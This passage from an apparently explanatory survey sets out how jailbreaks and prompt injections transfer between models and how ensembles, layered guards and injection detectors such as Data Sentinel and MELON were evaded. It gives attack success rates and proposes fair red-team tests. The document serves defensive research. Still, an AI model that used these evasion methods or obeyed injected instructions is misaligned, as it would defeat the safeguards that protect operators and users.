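3. A rule called CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or label can dominate, then ranks each label by its third-highest score.

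An attacker would have to fool several layers at several resolutions. The defence also seemed to pass a common check, because attacks on it produced changes that looked to a person like the target object.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the noise and CrossMax had mainly made the gradient useless to standard attacks. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the picture increases the model's error fastest. The researchers built their attack on a version of the defence with a plain average in place of CrossMax, averaging over many random draws of the noise, and then used it against the real defence. Their first report overstated the attack's success because a bug allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the figures below come from the corrected version.

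| Defence | Largest change allowed (1 = full colour scale) | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for different wrong answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting code | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| *Ensemble everything everywhere*, 10 classes | 0.031 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| *Ensemble everything everywhere*, 100 classes | 0.031 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

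The mixed-precision ensemble kept 1.5 per cent accuracy at a limit of 0.031, although its designers had reported 13.5 per cent at the much looser limit of 0.1.

Ensembles sometimes help. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) found that adversarially training an ensemble as one model made better use of a computing budget than training a larger single model. It attributes the robustness to this joint training rather than to combining models adversarially trained separately. *CARE* (2024) tested ordinary ensembles, including one that mixed different kinds of model, on four security datasets. The ensembles sometimes did slightly better than single models, but two of the attacks succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against every ensemble except one made of neural networks.

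### When attacks fail to transfer

In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which an attack on one image classifier should fail on another. If two models' gradients point the same way, a small change to the image that raises one model's error also raises the other's. If the gradients are at right angles, an attacker can still raise both errors by changing the image in a direction halfway between them. For small changes, each model's error rises at about 71 per cent of its fastest rate, so the attacker needs a change about 1.4 times as large to harm both models as much as an attack on one alone would harm that model.

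The team proves an upper limit for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label. The probability that such an attack transfers is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

The symbols refer to each model's loss, a score of how wrong its answer is:

- ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary pictures.
- ℓ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on an unaltered picture.
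- ε is the size of the change, and B is the steepest gradient.
- S is the greatest similarity between the two gradients, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for right angles.
- β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change between nearby pictures. A smooth model has a low β.

The limit holds only while the denominator is positive. Suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ is 0.2, ℓ is 3 and εB is 1. If βε² is 0.2, the limit is 25 per cent for gradients in the same direction and 18 per cent for gradients at right angles. If the models are less smooth and βε² is 0.7, the limit is 34 per cent even at right angles. The gradient of a less smooth model at one point is a poor guide to its behaviour nearby, so two models whose gradients differ at that point can still share weaknesses close to it.

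Yang and colleagues used projected gradient descent, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, to attack ensembles that classified handwritten digits. An ensemble trained only for different gradients classified none of the attacked images correctly, while one also trained for smoothness classified 93.0 per cent correctly. On small colour photographs, training for both kept accuracy at 50.5 per cent with a limit of 0.01, but only 15.1 per cent with a limit of 0.02.

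These are the designers' own figures, and later work suggests caution. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) used models from this method in ensembles that pick one member at random for each picture. A stronger attack greatly lowered the ensembles' measured robustness, and no member was robust by itself. This does not refute the original result, because the original ensembles averaged all their members.

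The method requires training the models together, so an operator who combines already-trained commercial models cannot use it. They can only hope that the developers' separate choices gave the models different weaknesses.

### Transfer between language models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced a search that uses a language model's gradients to find token strings that make it comply with forbidden requests. Some of these strings work for many requests and on other models. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), nobody had a way to build such universal strings directly against large closed models, so attackers built them on open models and relied on them to transfer.

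Attacks may transfer between models partly because the models learn similar things. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which different models tended to rely on the same fragile features of their input. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested the idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented text similarly.

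Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026), attacks transferred between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 90 to 91 per cent of the time on one set of questions, but attacks built on Qwen2.5-Max worked on OpenAI's o4-mini only 40 per cent of the time. Attacks built on o4-mini had more success against Qwen2.5-Max. The paper attributes the difference to OpenAI's stronger safety training. If so, the low figure is evidence that o4-mini was harder to attack, not that the two models had different weaknesses. Pairing them might then protect a user little better than using o4-mini alone.

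*CounterSteer* (2026) replayed prompt injection attacks that people had developed against other models. Only 7.0 per cent worked on a gpt-oss model, but this may partly be because the test prompts included two warnings about injected instructions. When the researchers removed both warnings, 25.4 per cent of a sample of the attacks worked.

Nearly all the attacks that transferred imitated the format of a conversation or a tool call. These imitations accounted for 90 to 97 per cent of the successes on both gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, and the two unrelated models failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance. Models from different developers all have to distinguish between speakers in a stream of text, so an attack on that ability can work on many of them.

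### Combining guards

A defender has to count a guard's false alarms as well as the attacks it misses. The table compares four rules for guards that each miss 10 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless messages. In the "overlapping" column, the second guard misses 60 per cent of the attacks the first one misses, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56. The last column assumes false alarms are independent.

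| Rule | Attacks missed, independent guards | Attacks missed, overlapping guards | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Block if either of two guards flags | 1% | 6% | 3.96% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 14% | 0.04% |
| Block if at least two of three flag | 2.8% | – | 0.12% |

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. One guard catches 90 attacks and blocks 1,998 harmless messages. If either guard can block a message, adding a second raises the number of harmless messages blocked to about 3,956. The second guard catches nine more attacks if its misses are independent of the first guard's, and four more if they overlap. Whether adding it is worthwhile depends on how harmful an attack would be. An operator might also send flagged messages for review instead of blocking them.

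Real guards can be much worse than those in the example. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several prompt-injection detectors on a mixture of benchmarks. When set to flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless inputs, the detectors caught between 0.9 and 12.5 per cent of attacks.

Language models that reason through a fixed set of questions can do better. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested such models as guards for public-service chatbots in Singapore, using 770 harmless messages and 159 attacks. The guard that the service now uses, based on a small Gemini model, missed about 21 attacks and flagged about 30 harmless messages. The team then combined guards by taking a weighted sum of their scores. Some pairs did modestly better than single guards, but adding more models often made the results worse. The attacks came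 from an automated attacker that had targeted the chatbots, so the test did not show how well the combinations would resist attacks aimed at the guards themselves.

For such an attacker, the percentages in the table indicate how many attempts a successful attack would take. If every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of getting past two independent guards, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success. With the overlapping guards, 12 would be enough. Real attempts vary in difficulty, as the tests of deployed models showed, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer.

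### Attacking the whole stack

Operators often surround a model with several safeguards and estimate their combined strength from tests of each one. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared such estimates with attacks on the assembled system. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model:

- a filter for improbable text;
- a check for unusual tokens;
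- two probes that read the model's hidden states;
- a warning in the prompt;
- a vote over responses to randomly altered copies of the prompt;
- a guard model.

An automated search tried to make the model fulfil 100 harmful requests, in three separate runs. In the estimates below, a harmful request counts as fulfilled only if the attacker could get it past each safeguard separately, and a harmless request counts as refused if any safeguard on its own led to a refusal.

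| | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. It let through 3 per cent of attacks by itself, so the test was too small to tell whether adding the other six models improved on that. When those six were used together without the guard model, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the best of the six alone and 74 per cent with no safeguards.

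Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that estimates from separate tests make a stack of safeguards look more effective than it is. They attribute the difference to safeguards interfering with one another, but part of it may come from luck in the attacker's search. The text filter and the token check each blocked almost none of these attacks. Separate tests gave an estimate that 65 per cent of attacks would get past both, but 72 per cent got past the assembled pair, close to the result with no safeguards. The estimate was too low because it counted only requests on which the attack succeeded in every separate run, and the search did not succeed on the same requests each time.

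Interference explains the refusals more convincingly. The assembled system refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen to provoke false refusals.

The ranking of the safeguards also changed with the attacker, so a defender who tested against only one attacker might have kept the wrong safeguard. When another language model rewrote the requests, the share that got past the guard rose from 3 to 19 per cent, even though this attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. The warning in the prompt, which had done nothing against the first attacker, let through only 7 per cent of requests from the second.

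Both models in the study are old and small, and the tests covered only jailbreaks. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested combinations of defences against prompt injection on an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Attacks tailored to the whole combination succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against one pair of defences and 11.0 per cent against another. Four defences together also let through 8.0 per cent, so the extra defences gave no more protection than the better pair. The extra defences also interfered with the agent's work, and in one case caused a malformed tool request that stopped a legitimate payment.

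### Layers that do different jobs

Safeguards can do different jobs even if the models inside them are similar. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time without additional safeguards, and that none succeeded with the layered protections of its "auto mode". The benefit comes from adding checks that do a different job from the model performing the user's task, so the result is not evidence that mixing architectures or developers makes a system safer.

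*BrowseSafe++* (2026) suggests why giving models different jobs might help. It asked 15 models to carry out a task using web pages that contained injected instructions, and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained an attack. When detection was their only job, the models flagged 74 per cent of the injections they themselves had followed during the task. A second copy of a model, used only for detection, could therefore catch many of the first copy's mistakes, though about a quarter would still get past both.

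A small model trained for detection did even better than the large general models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on the benchmark's main score. An operator adding a second layer of defence may get more from a specialist model than from another leading chatbot.

These attackers may not have tried to fool both layers together. An attacker who can test against the full system may find instructions that the detector classifies as harmless but that still work on the agent. The most effective tailored attacks in *DefenseComposer* often resembled ordinary data, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link. A layer that requires the user to approve payments could stop such an attack without detecting it, provided the user notices the change.

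### New weak points

Each added model also gives an attacker another target, which they could take over by, for example, tampering with its weights or breaking into the service that runs it. If each of five suppliers had an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised in this way, the chance of at least one compromise would be 4.9 per cent.

The damage from one compromised guard depends on how the system combines its members' judgements. Suppose three independent guards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and an attacker makes one of them approve everything.

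| Rule | Attacks missed with three honest guards | Attacks missed with one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Any guard can block | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two guards must agree to block | 2.8% | 19% |
| All three must agree to block | 27.1% | 100% |

The first rule resists this kind of takeover best, but it lets a compromised guard stop the service by flagging every message. No rule protects against a leak. If an operator sends a patient's record to three companies, an intruder at any one of them can read it.

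The step that combines the answers can be another weak point. If each member returns only "safe" or "unsafe", ordinary software can count the votes, but longer answers often go to another model, which combines them into a final version. Suppose a web page contains an injected instruction and one member quotes it in its answer, perhaps to warn about it. The combining model then reads the instruction too, and may follow it even if no member did.

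There is some evidence that models which check hostile text can be fooled by it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked Data Sentinel, a defence that has a model try to repeat a secret key while reading suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system assumes the text contains an injection. Their attacks got past this check every time and still redirected the main model to a different task.

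Comparing two runs of one model was no safer. A defence called MELON runs an agent once on the user's request and once on a harmless summarizing task. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time even when the attacker did not know about the second run, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew and wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run.

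An operator can reduce these risks by giving the combining model no tools and passing it short, fixed fields instead of full answers. This limits what an injected instruction can do, but the short fields also leave out much of the detail that makes combining long answers worthwhile.

### A fair comparison

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The papers that proposed these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Against three of the four filters they tested, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and against the fourth, 71 per cent. They say the attacks also worked against combinations of guards, but give no figure.

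They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. In the scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the people, collectively, every time. A fair test along these lines would meet four conditions:

1. The attacker knows how the complete defence works and designs attacks for it.
2. The attacker has plenty of computing power, so that a low success rate reflects the strength of the defence.
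3. The test includes several kinds of attack, with human attackers among them.
4. People check the results, because attacks can also fool an automatic grader.

Besides these conditions on the attacker, a comparison between longer reasoning, repeated samples and mixed models has to control for how much computation each defence uses. Otherwise, a panel of three models might do better only because it used three times as much.

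Suppose an operator can spend 12 cents on each request. That might buy one long chain of reasoning from the best model, six short answers from the same model, or one medium-length answer from each of three models. Money is a better common measure than tokens because a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. If speed matters, the experimenter should also report how long each arrangement takes, since separate models can run at the same time but the steps of a single chain must run in order.

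The experimenter would then develop new attacks against each arrangement, with the same number of attempts and the same computing budget for planning them. Reusing attacks built against the single model would favour the panel, because the attacker would not have searched for weaknesses that the panel's members share. All three arrangements should receive the same harmless requests, so that none can score better by refusing more. The experimenter should also test the best model at its ordinary setting as a fourth arrangement, to show whether the extra computation helps at all.

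Zaremba and colleagues varied the length of reasoning under attack, and Chen compared repeated samples with mixed models on ordinary questions. Neither study compared longer reasoning, repeated sampling and mixed models under attack using equal compute.
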